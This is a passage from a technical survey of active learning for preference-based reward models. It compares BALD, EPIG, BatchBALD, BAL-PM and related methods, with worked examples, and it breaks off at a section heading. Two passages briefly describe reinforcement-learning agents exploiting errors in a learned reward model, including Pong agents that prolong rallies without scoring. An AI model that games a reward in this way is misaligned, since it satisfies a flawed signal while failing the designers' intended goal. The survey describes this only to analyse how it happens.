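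Ordinary training can inflate the scale of the returns. When the model already predicts an answer correctly, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the returns move further apart, from 0.31 at a difference of 1 to 0.007 at a difference of 5. If some setting of the network's weights predicts every answer correctly, the loss has no minimum, and the returns keep growing until a weight penalty or the end of training stops them. A flexible network can predict a few dozen answers correctly, including the careless ones.

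Long clips have a similar effect because a return is a sum over steps. Two samples that disagree by ±0.02 per step disagree by ±0.5 over 25 steps and by ±5 over 250, so the score rises from 0.044 to 0.94 bits. If the sign of the disagreement varies randomly from step to step, the sum grows only with the square root of the length, and the same rise takes 2,500 steps. The formula assumes that people judge long clips more reliably in the same proportion, which is doubtful when they must weigh 250 steps from memory.

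The learner can check the scale against answers kept out of training. It multiplies all the samples' return differences by a common factor and picks the factor that makes those answers most probable. Comparisons cannot separate the scale from β, but the score depends only on their product, which comparisons do determine. Repeating questions provides another check. A person who prefers an option with probability 0.62 gives the same answer twice only 53% of the time, compared with 99% at a probability of 0.993. Assuming that some answers are random also reduces the inflation. With the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the inflated score of 0.94 bits drops to 0.69.

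### Pairs that are too different to compare

Even a well-calibrated β can be wrong for particular questions. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, use a model in which each person has a favourite point $w$ in a space of items, such as a favourite shade of blue, and tends to prefer the item closer to it:

$$P(p \succ q) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(k\,(\|w-q\|^2 - \|w-p\|^2)\big)$$

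Here $k$ plays the role of β. Moving the two items apart increases the difference in squared distances, so with a constant $k$ the learner favours the most extreme pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people find such pairs hard because the items lack common ground for a comparison. In their alternative, the noise grows with the distance between the person's favourite point and each item:

$$P(p \succ q) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\frac{\|w-q\|^2 - \|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4 + \|w-p\|^4}}\right)$$

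A one-dimensional example shows the effect. The person's favourite shade is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the learner can compare two shades at −r and +r. The scores in bits are:

| r | Constant noise, k = 1 | Noise that grows with distance, σ₀ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The most extreme pair looks perfect with constant noise, but with growing noise the best pair is at r = 1, and very distant shades make as poor a question as very similar ones. Which column is right depends on how people actually answer. The score can't be used to decide between them, because each column is calculated from an assumed response model.

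### People who do not follow the formula

People may also change how they choose when a question is hard. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each compared three pairs of kidney patients. In one pair, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life and a patient without one would gain 20. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews.

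They then simulated what such indecision does to a learner that chooses its questions with BALD and assumes Bradley-Terry answers. The simulated person judged candidates by five features and followed the formula on easy questions. On questions where strong reasons pulled both ways, or where no reason carried much weight, the person used a shortcut instead. The learner kept asking until its estimate stopped moving, and the experiment covered 40 random sets of true feature weights. The table gives the value lost when the learned weights choose among five candidates, as a share of the available range:

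| Shortcut on hard questions | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

When the person used a shortcut, the learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the error was negligible when the person always followed the formula. Two of the shortcuts also biased the weights in a recognisable way. Following the most important feature inflated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs, and picking similar candidates pulled the weights towards the person's own features in 35 of 40.

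The small average losses suggest decent choices in typical cases, but they are less reassuring for reinforcement learning. An agent searches for behaviour with unusually high predicted reward, and may find the cases where the model is most wrong.

Discarding the hard questions does not help. In another test, a learner that threw away every undecided answer had a total weight error of 0.34 after 100 questions, about twice the error from forced choices that followed the formula. The discarded answers were not a random sample, so the remaining ones were unrepresentative. Flanigan and Si also tried learners that were not given the shape of the noise and had to fit it. This slowed learning from forced choices but made almost no difference when people could report indecision.

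### Several people treated as one

Those simulations concern a single person with several priorities, but pooling answers from different people creates another kind of error. Suppose 70% of a company's raters always prefer short replies and 30% always prefer long ones. The best single reward function scores short replies 0.85 higher than long ones, so it predicts that a rater will choose the short reply with probability 0.7. The learner then attributes 0.88 bits of noise to each answer, although no rater is unsure. The uncertainty comes from not knowing who is answering, and a learner that kept track of the raters could remove it by asking each one a single question.

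With three groups of raters, there may be no reward function that fits. Suppose equal numbers of raters rank three replies as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. After enough answers, all posterior samples converge to this fit, and the information gain falls to zero. The learner then moves on to other questions, even though its predictions for all three pairs are wrong. Separate reward functions for each group would solve the problem but require more answers.

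Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why a wrong model is especially harmful in active learning. The learner uses the model twice, first to choose the data and then to interpret them. Write $f^*$ for the truth, $\bar f$ for the best function that the model can express, and $\hat f$ for the function that the learner ends up with. The average squared error on later inputs is then

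$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first term is the error from the model's limitations, which no amount of data can change. The second is the error from having limited data. The last term depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction. Suppose a person picks the first option with probability 0.8, the model's best possible estimate is 0.7, and the learner's current estimate is 0.6. Both errors are downward, and the total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04. If the learner's estimate is 0.8 instead, the errors cancel and the total is zero.

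Information gain does not account for this last term, or for whether the chosen questions resemble the ones that matter later. The error bound that Tang and colleagues prove is proportional to the worst mismatch between these two sets of questions. If one kind of pair makes up 20% of later use but only 2% of the questions asked, the bound is at least ten times as large as with a perfect match. They add terms for both effects to the information score, and in their experiments this did better than information gain alone. Their theory covers regression with squared error, so its numbers do not apply directly to preference answers. A simpler precaution is to ask some questions at random, which provides a representative sample for checking the learner's predictions.

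### What the two entropies measure

Even with the right response model, researchers disagree about whether expected entropy measures noise and information gain measures missing knowledge. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* compares two states of belief about the probability $p$ of an answer:

| Belief about p | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Information gain |
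|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first learner knows nothing about $p$, while the second has ruled out all but two values. A measure of ignorance should therefore be highest in the first row, but information gain is highest in the second. The paper concludes that the score measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The paper also objects that the score changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider. For example, a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.04 bits, and one between 0.45 and 0.85 scores 0.08.

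The subtraction is also open to objection because expected entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, and that estimate depends on what it has not yet learned. A learner with no information should arguably have both maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves nothing for noise, even when the answers are noisy. In three of the paper's four image-classification tests, the estimated noise started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed.

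The numbers in the table are still right for choosing questions, however. A learner that knows nothing about $p$ gains 0.28 bits from the first answer and 0.20 from a second answer to the same question, because each answer narrows the range of $p$ only a little. A learner that knows $p$ is either 0 or 1, but not which, gains a full bit from the first answer and nothing afterwards. The paper accepts the mathematics and notes that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the score for reducing uncertainty about the parameters, so its criticism applies mainly to people who read a low score as proof that a reward model is reliable.

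*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) supports this defence using simple models in which the true values can be calculated exactly. It compares BALD with how far the uncertainty of a prediction would fall after infinitely many observations, and with how much the next observation would teach about the parameters. BALD was a better estimate of the second. This helps to explain why BALD chose better data in active learning even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall. A learner that picks one question at a time needs to know what the next observation would teach. The paper does not claim that this holds in every setting, and it stresses that BALD relies on answers simulated by the current model, which may be poor when there are few data.

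It also argues that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision being made. Variance is the right measure when the loss is squared error, and entropy is right when the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual answer.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would lead to good choices of data. It uses image collections with several human labels per image, which make it possible to calculate a model's true regret on each image. Regret is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Under logarithmic loss, information gain is the Bayesian estimate of this regret.

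They then let the learner label the images with the highest true regret. On a suite of image-classification datasets, the median result was 0.2% or 4% worse than with random choice, depending on the type of training labels. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, it was 2.8% or 7.5% better. On both, choosing labels by standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better than choosing them by true regret.

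The result makes sense because the regret describes the current model's error on one image, while the value of a label depends on how it changes the retrained model everywhere else. If $R(D)$ is the average loss on later inputs after training on $D$, the best single label maximises the expected error reduction:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[R(D) - R(D \cup \{(x,y)\})\big]$$

Computing this exactly means retraining the model for every candidate and every possible answer, which is the cost that BALD was designed to avoid.

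### A question that cannot change the decision

The same gap between information and usefulness exists in reward learning. Let the delivery robot choose between a fast run, a careful run, leaving the coffee at the door and leaving it in the kitchen. The learner has four equally plausible samples, which give these returns:

| Sample | Fast run | Careful run | Door | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
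| 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

With β = 1, the question "door or kitchen?" has an information gain of 0.87 bits, and "fast or careful?" has 0.16, so BALD selects the first. Whatever the owner answers, the robot should still make one of the two runs, and each still has an expected return of 9.5.

If the learner asks about the runs instead, the total weight of the samples that agree with the answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The robot then makes the preferred run, with an expected return of 9.73, so this question provides the entire benefit even though it has less than a fifth of the other question's information.

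### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a score that counts only information about predictions the designer cares about. The designer supplies a distribution of target questions $Q_*$, with answers $y_*$. The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) of a candidate question is the average information that its answer provides about the answer to a random target:

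$$\mathrm{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_*}\big[I(y;\, y_* \mid Q, Q_*, D)\big]$$

To estimate it from M samples, the learner first computes the joint probability of each pair of answers:

$$\hat P(y, y_*) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P_i(y \mid Q)\,P_i(y_* \mid Q_*)$$

It then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from this joint distribution to the product $\hat P(y)\hat P(y_*)$ and averages it over the targets. If the samples' predictions for the candidate are unrelated to their predictions for the target, the joint distribution equals the product and the divergence is zero.

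When "fast or careful?" is the only target in the robot example, the question about the door and the kitchen scores zero and the question about the runs scores 0.03 bits. This ranking depends heavily on the choice of targets. If the learner draws them evenly from all six possible pairs, "door or kitchen?" is also a target, and it scores highest again.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the two scores can differ without limit. In their example, the learner measures an unknown function on a line, where only nearby points have related values, but needs predictions only between 0 and 1. Measurements at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 provide about half a bit each, so the learner gains about 50 bits of information about the function but practically none about its values between 0 and 1. As the measurements become more numerous and more distant, the BALD score goes to infinity while the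 useful information goes to zero.

The problem also appeared in an experiment on artificial two-dimensional classification, where BALD produced worse classifiers as the candidate pool grew. This happened because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs, and the sampled models disagree most about those. Across a range of datasets, EPIG often did better than BALD, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant to the task. These tests involved classification, but BALD can fail in the same way on preference pools that contain clips of behaviour no trained agent would produce.

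*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which studies preference learning in a simulated human-robot system, also suggests that when outcomes have many dimensions, information gain can favor questions on which extrapolations disagree in regions where the data hardly constrain the reward. When answers were noisy, though, information gain still benefited from separating noise from uncertainty that more data could reduce.

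EPIG can also target questions that the learner is not allowed to ask. For example, if privacy rules keep medical conversations away from raters, the learner can use those conversations as targets and ask raters only about public texts.

### Information about behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define what it means for two reward functions to be alike. A function $f(w, w')$ gives a high value when the reward functions with parameters $w$ and $w'$ agree in the way that matters, for instance by ranking trajectories in the same order. The learner asks the question that maximises

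$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(y \mid Q,w)\,P(y \mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(y \mid Q,w)\big]}$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the current posterior. The formula gives the expected similarity of two reward functions drawn after the answer arrives. Like BALD, it needs no refitting, because the answer probabilities do the work of updating the posterior.

For the robot, let $f$ be 0 if two samples have the same best action and −1 if they do not. Two random samples currently have different best actions half the time, so the expected score is −0.5. An answer about the door and the kitchen would leave it unchanged, while one about the runs would raise it to −0.39, so the learner asks about the runs. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the updated posterior probability of $w$, which rewards the learner for reducing uncertainty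 about the parameters themselves.

Ellis and colleagues tested the new rule in three settings where the learner asks questions in one domain and uses the reward in another. The first used artificial features whose distribution changed between domains. In the second, the learner asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient and then applied the reward to a different arm. In the third, the learner asked about comments on a veterinary forum, and the learned measure of writing quality was tested on a philosophy forum. Simulated people answered in line with the true reward about 95% of the time. The new rule outperformed information gain in all three settings, by up to 85%.

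Part of this advantage comes from examples from the target domain, which the new rule could use and information gain could not. The results therefore show the value of these examples when a designer has them. The experiments also used reward models with few parameters, and Ellis and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, focus directly on the choice between policies. Their method draws reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy on each one, which yields a set $\Pi_c$ of policies that could plausibly be the best. Write $G(\pi)$ for the uncertain expected return of policy π. The learner first finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain:

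$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big)$$

It then asks the question that provides the most information about this difference:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid Q, D\big)$$

In the robot example, one of the two runs is best under each sample, so these two runs form the candidate set. The door question gives no information about the difference between them, while the question about the runs gives 0.16 bits.

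Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that gathers food in a small grid and can ask for a rating of each item. Both plausible routes include the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can solve the task with two questions, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

The method does not use a more direct score, the information about which policy is best, because tracking a distribution over all policies is intractable and the score would waste questions on policies with nearly equal returns. If the posterior is a Gaussian process, both steps of the method reduce to comparing variances. Training the candidate policies takes the most computation, which the learner can reduce by updating them only occasionally and starting from the previous versions.

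These rules save questions by ignoring whatever does not affect the expected use, so they work less well if the use changes. If building work blocks both of the robot's runs, the owner's view on the door and the kitchen starts to matter, and a learner that never asked about it has to guess. The rules also depend on the same response model as BALD, so an inflated reward scale makes answers look too reliable under any of them.

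A learner can also keep the ordinary information score and change the prior. *Asking Smarter Questions* does this for a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task. The prior keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about features the person paid attention to, becomes flat for relevant features the person neglected, and stays concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so information gain favours pairs that differ in them.

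In simulation, this prior raised the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13% on average after five questions, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 participants, the prior also improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, this instruction eventually made results worse, because the answers no longer contained any information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

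## Choosing many questions at once

A learner that asks one question at a time has to refit its reward models after every answer while people wait. In Biyik and colleagues' tests with a simulated robot, choosing each question based on all the previous answers took between 36 and 146 seconds, depending on the task. Choosing ten questions together cut this to about three seconds each, although part of the speedup came from searching a fixed pool instead of a continuous space of trajectories. Batches also let several people answer in parallel.

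Batches are hard to avoid with language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses batches of 50 questions because labels come back too slowly to ask one question at a time. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses batches of 320.

Scoring every pair as before and filling the batch with the highest scorers tends to select pairs that resemble each other, because similar pairs get similar scores. When Melo and colleagues filled a batch this way, at least ten of its 320 questions concerned summaries of the same Reddit post.

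### Asking the same question twice

Query B from the earlier tables has predictions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, and an information gain of 0.690 bits. Suppose a batch contains B and a copy of it. Their individual scores add up to 1.38 bits, but the two answers together provide much less information.

To see how much, the learner has to consider both answers together. If a reward model is correct, the noise in one answer doesn't depend on the noise in the other, so the probability of a pair of answers is the product of the model's probabilities for each. A member that predicts 0.95 gives "first option both times" a probability of 0.9025, and a member that predicts 0.05 gives it 0.0025. Averaged over the five members, the probability is 0.5425 for "first option both times", 0.3625 for "second option both times", and 0.0475 for each of the two mixed outcomes. The entropy of these four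 outcomes is 1.427 bits, of which 2 × 0.286 bits are noise. That leaves 0.854 bits of information, so the second copy adds only 0.164 bits.

Each further copy of B would add even less. Repeating B can only show whether the first two members or the last three are right, and the uncertainty about that is h(0.4), or 0.971 bits. Ten copies therefore provide at most 0.971 bits, although their individual scores total 6.9 bits.

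Now take a new query E, with predictions of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. Its single score is also 0.690, but it divides the members along different lines:

| Batch | Sum of single scores | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| B and a copy of B | 1.38 | 0.854 |
| B and D | 0.89 | 0.849 |
| B and E | 1.38 | 1.367 |

E adds 0.677 bits to B, about four times as much as the copy does, but adding up the questions' individual scores makes the first and last batches look equally good.

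### The joint score

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score a whole batch by the information that all its answers together give about the parameters. For a batch of $b$ questions, this is

$$I(\theta;\, y_1,\dots,y_b \mid D) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b \mid D) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y_i \mid Q_i,\theta)\big]$$

The second term is a plain sum because the answers are independent once the reward function is known. The first term needs the probability of every combination of answers, which the learner estimates from M samples as

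$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_b) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{b}P_j(y_i \mid Q_i)$$

Checking every possible batch is hopeless, since even a pool of 200 questions contains about $2 \times 10^{16}$ batches of ten. BatchBALD therefore builds the batch greedily:

1. Start with the question that has the highest single score.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the joint score of the batch so far plus that candidate.
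3. Add the candidate with the highest joint score, and repeat until the batch is full.

A greedy batch of any size gets at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible joint score, because joint information is submodular, like the volume in volume removal. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition*, a lecture on the method, goes through the proof. At every step, at least one remaining question closes $1/b$ or more of the gap between the current score and the best possible score, so after $b$ greedy steps at most $(1-1/b)^b$ of the original gap is left. A batch of ten therefore gets at least 65% of the best possible score. The guarantee assumes that the learner computes the joint score exactly, and it covers only the information predicted by the samples, not the accuracy of the reward model.

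With dropout, every question in the batch has to use the same set of masks. If each question had its own masks, the calculation could not match a sample's prediction for B with the same sample's prediction for the copy, so it would miss the overlap between the two questions. An ensemble avoids this problem as long as its members stay in the same order.

In one experiment on images, Kirsch and colleagues put three slightly noisy copies of every handwritten digit into the pool and chose ten images per round. Choosing the images with the highest BALD scores did worse than choosing at random, but the copies did not hurt BatchBALD's performance. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 when choosing by highest BALD score, and performed almost as well as choosing one image at a time.

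The drawback of BatchBALD is its computation time. Ten pairwise questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and 320 have more than $10^{96}$. When there are too many combinations to list, BatchBALD estimates the joint entropy from a random sample of them, but it is still slow. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, timed it on a pool of 10,000 images with ten classes. Choosing ten images took over nine minutes, and choosing 500 took more than eight hours. Selecting the images with the highest individual scores took 0.2 seconds in both cases.

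The joint score can also be higher for a repeated question than for a new one. In the table, a copy of B adds slightly more to the batch than D does, so a greedy learner choosing between them would take the copy. Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, give a toy problem in which BatchBALD picks the same point twice for a batch of two. They say this happens because the score doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge. But the score does subtract the noise, and repeating a question is informative as long as mistakes are independent. People's mistakes may not be independent, because someone who sees the same pair twice in one sitting will probably remember their first answer and repeat it.

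Ober and colleagues propose choosing the batch whose predicted probabilities have the covariance matrix with the largest determinant. For two questions, the determinant is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(p_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_1,p_2)^2$$

which is zero for exact copies, so this rule never picks them. In five runs on a set of small photographs, it was much faster than BatchBALD and also more accurate.

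### The limit set by the number of samples

Joint information can also be written as the fall in uncertainty about which sample is right:

$$I(\theta;\, y_1,\dots,y_b) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_b) \le H(\theta) = \log_2 M$$

M equally weighted samples start with $\log_2 M$ bits of uncertainty, and the answers cannot remove more than that. A batch of any size can therefore provide at most 2.32 bits with five samples and 6.64 bits with 100. The single scores of four copies of B add up to 2.76 bits, which is more than the limit for five samples.

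A small ensemble limits how much information a batch can provide. With five samples the limit is 2.32 bits, and queries B and E already use 1.367 of them. In a batch of 320 questions, the average contribution cannot exceed 0.0073 bits, which is about the information gain of query A, a near coin toss. Since the first few picks take most of the total, later candidates differ very little, and small errors in the estimate can decide their order. The true posterior may still contain plenty of uncertainty at that point, but five samples cannot represent it. The learner would need 1,024 samples to represent every combination of ten independent yes-or-no facts about a person.

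The covariance method is also limited by the number of samples. With M samples, the estimated matrix has a determinant of zero for every batch of M or more questions, so the method cannot tell those batches apart. Ober and colleagues adjust the matrix to correct for this, but the adjustment cannot recover disagreements that are missing from the samples.

The joint score can still be useful when its limit is low. In the experiment with copied digits, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal used only ten dropout masks for batches of ten, so no batch could score above 3.32 bits, yet BatchBALD still worked despite the copies. Perhaps only the first few picks need to be good, if the rest are no worse than random. In a batch of 320, most of the questions would then be chosen effectively at random.

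### Random selection weighted by score

If chance will decide many of the picks anyway, the learner can add randomness deliberately. Kirsch and colleagues point out that a learner that takes the top scorers assumes the ranking will stay the same as answers arrive. They trained a network on 20 digits, then compared its original ranking of BALD scores with its rankings as it received more labels. Agreement fell steadily, and fell most for the highest scorers.

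They therefore treat today's score as a noisy guess at tomorrow's. In the version they recommend for BALD, the chance of picking question $i$ is

$$P(i) \propto s_i^{\kappa}$$

where $s_i$ is its single score and κ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With κ = 1, the first pick among the four original queries would be B 68% of the time, D 20%, C 11% and A less than 1%. With κ = 8, it would almost always be B. A softmax version uses $e^{\kappa s_i}$ instead, and another version uses only the question's rank.

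In code, the learner adds suitable random noise to the logarithm of each score and takes the top candidates as usual, which takes almost no extra time. On the copied digits, this method did nearly as well as BatchBALD.

However, the method does not account for similarity between questions. If one Reddit post appears in ten high-scoring pairs, each pair has its own chance of being selected, so the post may still appear in much of the batch.

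### Choosing questions that lie far apart

A learner can avoid near-copies directly if it can measure the distance between questions. Biyik and colleagues do this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of trajectory features. For such a reward, only the difference between the two trajectories' features matters, so questions with nearly the same difference are nearly identical.

The methods first reduce a pool of 500,000 questions to the 200 with the highest information gain, then pick ten of these. One method, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two closest questions and drops the one with the lower score until ten are left. Another groups the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each.

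Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. It combines each question's score $q_i$ with a similarity $S_{ij}$, which is 1 for identical questions and approaches 0 as they move apart. In its simplest form, the value of a batch of two is

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S_{12}^2)$$

Suppose B has a near-copy with the same score and a similarity to B of 0.99. A batch of B and the near-copy has a value of 0.0045. If D has a similarity to B of only 0.1, a batch of B and D has a value of 0.019, so the learner picks D over the near-copy even though D's score is less than a third as high. For larger batches, the learner adds questions greedily, as in BatchBALD.

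Biyik and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task. The determinantal method was best on four tasks, and successive elimination was best on the fifth, a spacecraft landing. Taking the top-scoring questions came last overall. With similar computing time, the determinantal method also beat a direct search for the batch with the highest joint information on every task but the landing. This is probably because the search is hard, not because the joint score is flawed. The simulated users never made mistakes, so the tests don't cover the one good reason to ask similar questions, which is to check a doubtful answer.

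A neural reward model has no list of hand-written features, so the learner needs another way to compare questions. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes each pair of clips by the reward model's predicted difference in reward at every step. It then groups the pairs into clusters and takes one question from each. An automatic rule sets the number of clusters, so the batch shrinks when many candidates are alike.

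Before this step, they favour clips that the agent's current policy would be likely to produce, because better reward estimates for behaviour the agent has abandoned do little to improve the agent. They then discard pairs on which all the ensemble members favour the same clip, and rank the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. They chose this measure over information gain because it suits small ensembles like theirs, which has three members. Among the example queries, B has a gap of 0.90, C has 0.40 and A has 0.10, while D would be discarded.

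DUO did better than most other methods on seven simulated walking and manipulation tasks, and removing any of its three parts made the results worse. Some of the advantage came from timing, because the clustering step makes batches smaller and so spreads the same number of questions over more of the agent's training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on a four-legged walking task, all of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

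### BAL-PM: adding the variety of prompts

For language models, Melo and colleagues measure variety with the model's own internal representation of text. Their method, Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), scores each candidate by its usual information gain plus a bonus for a prompt unlike those already chosen. A candidate consists of a prompt $x$ and two replies, and its total score is

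$$\hat I + \lambda\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

The bracketed term estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they are spread. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the data, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts within $D(x)/2$ of the prompt. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. Melo and colleagues tuned the settings $d$ and λ to 1 and 0.01.

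With these settings, the first chosen neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, the second by another 0.005 and the third by another 0.0033. The information scores in this experiment were probably far smaller than query B's 0.690 bits, so these reductions could still matter. When Melo and colleagues tuned the softmax version of random selection on the same task, the best κ was 10,000, so score differences of one ten-thousandth were large enough to affect which queries were selected.

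The learner estimates the information gain with an ensemble of adapters. Each adapter here is a small separate network that takes the language model's output as its input, unlike the low-rank adapters described earlier, which change the model's weights. The language model stays frozen and processes every text only once, before the learning starts. After each batch, the learner retrains only the adapters, so one graphics processor was enough even with a language model of 140 billion parameters.

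While it fills a batch, BAL-PM updates the neighbour counts after every pick but leaves the information scores unchanged. It therefore needs far less computation than BatchBALD, and it avoids the $\log_2 M$ limit because the bonus does not depend on the ensemble. This also means that BAL-PM misses some kinds of overlap. If two unrelated prompts each come with one short reply and one long one, the answers may reveal the same preference for brevity, but the method counts the questions as different.

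Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with a pool of about 92,000 pairs. They measured how much probability the reward model assigned to people's answers on test data. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same result. On summaries of news articles, which differed from the training data, it needed 68% fewer. After 24,000 labels, its reward model matched one trained on the whole Reddit dataset.

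Choosing the questions that scored highest on information gain alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit test. This method beat random selection on the news articles but fell behind BAL-PM as the number of labels grew. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, compared with nearly all of BAL-PM's. Larger language models did not improve this method's results, while BAL-PM's saving stayed between 31% and 33%. BAL-PM also did better than all three versions of random selection weighted by score.

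The pool's 92,000 pairs share only about 14,000 prompts, which favors a method that avoids repeated prompts. But variety alone does not explain the result, because BAL-PM did worse without the information score. It also did much worse when predictive entropy replaced information gain. This fits the earlier argument about noise, since people who label such data typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

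The bonus for new prompts had the most influence on the score at the start of training. Information gain became relatively more important as the learner used up the unfamiliar prompts. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* found a similar pattern on another dataset. A method that spreads its questions widely did well early on and then stalled, while one that chooses them by the model's uncertainty started slowly and caught up.

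BAL-PM depends on the language model placing similar prompts close together. Melo and colleagues warn that if nonsense prompts are scattered across the space instead of forming one cluster, each will look new and receive a large bonus. They measured only how well the reward model predicts people's answers, and did not train a language model on the learned reward. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a different selection rule and examines whether choosing questions still helps when a strong language model already supplies varied and relevant candidates.

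## Experiments on simulated control tasks

Simulated robot tasks and video games have a true reward function, which makes them convenient for testing ways of choosing questions. The researcher hides this function from the learner and uses it to answer the learner's questions automatically and to grade the trained agent. This lets the researcher collect thousands of answers with little effort and test every method with the same simulated labeller. However, the labeller is often unrealistically consistent. In many of these experiments, it always prefers the clip with the higher true return, however small the difference.

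### The first ensemble rule

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. They also ran ablations, which change one part of a method to see how much it contributes. One kept the ensemble but picked questions at random. A simulated labeller answered 700 questions for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each game. The team averaged results over five runs per robotics task and three per game.

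The rule made performance worse on some tasks, which the text doesn't name. The results appear only as learning curves, but the curves give little reason to expect large savings.

Some details of the set-up may have limited the benefit. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained agent. If the rule counted votes, the three models could only agree or split two to one, so the learner could not rank the pairs on which they split.

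The timing of the questions had a clearer effect than how they were selected. When the learner asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A better acquisition rule could not have prevented this, because the early clips did not show the behaviour that the agent developed later.

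Better question selection would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing to train on one game cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so a selection rule that halved the number of labels would have saved about $18.

### Easy tasks and rare events

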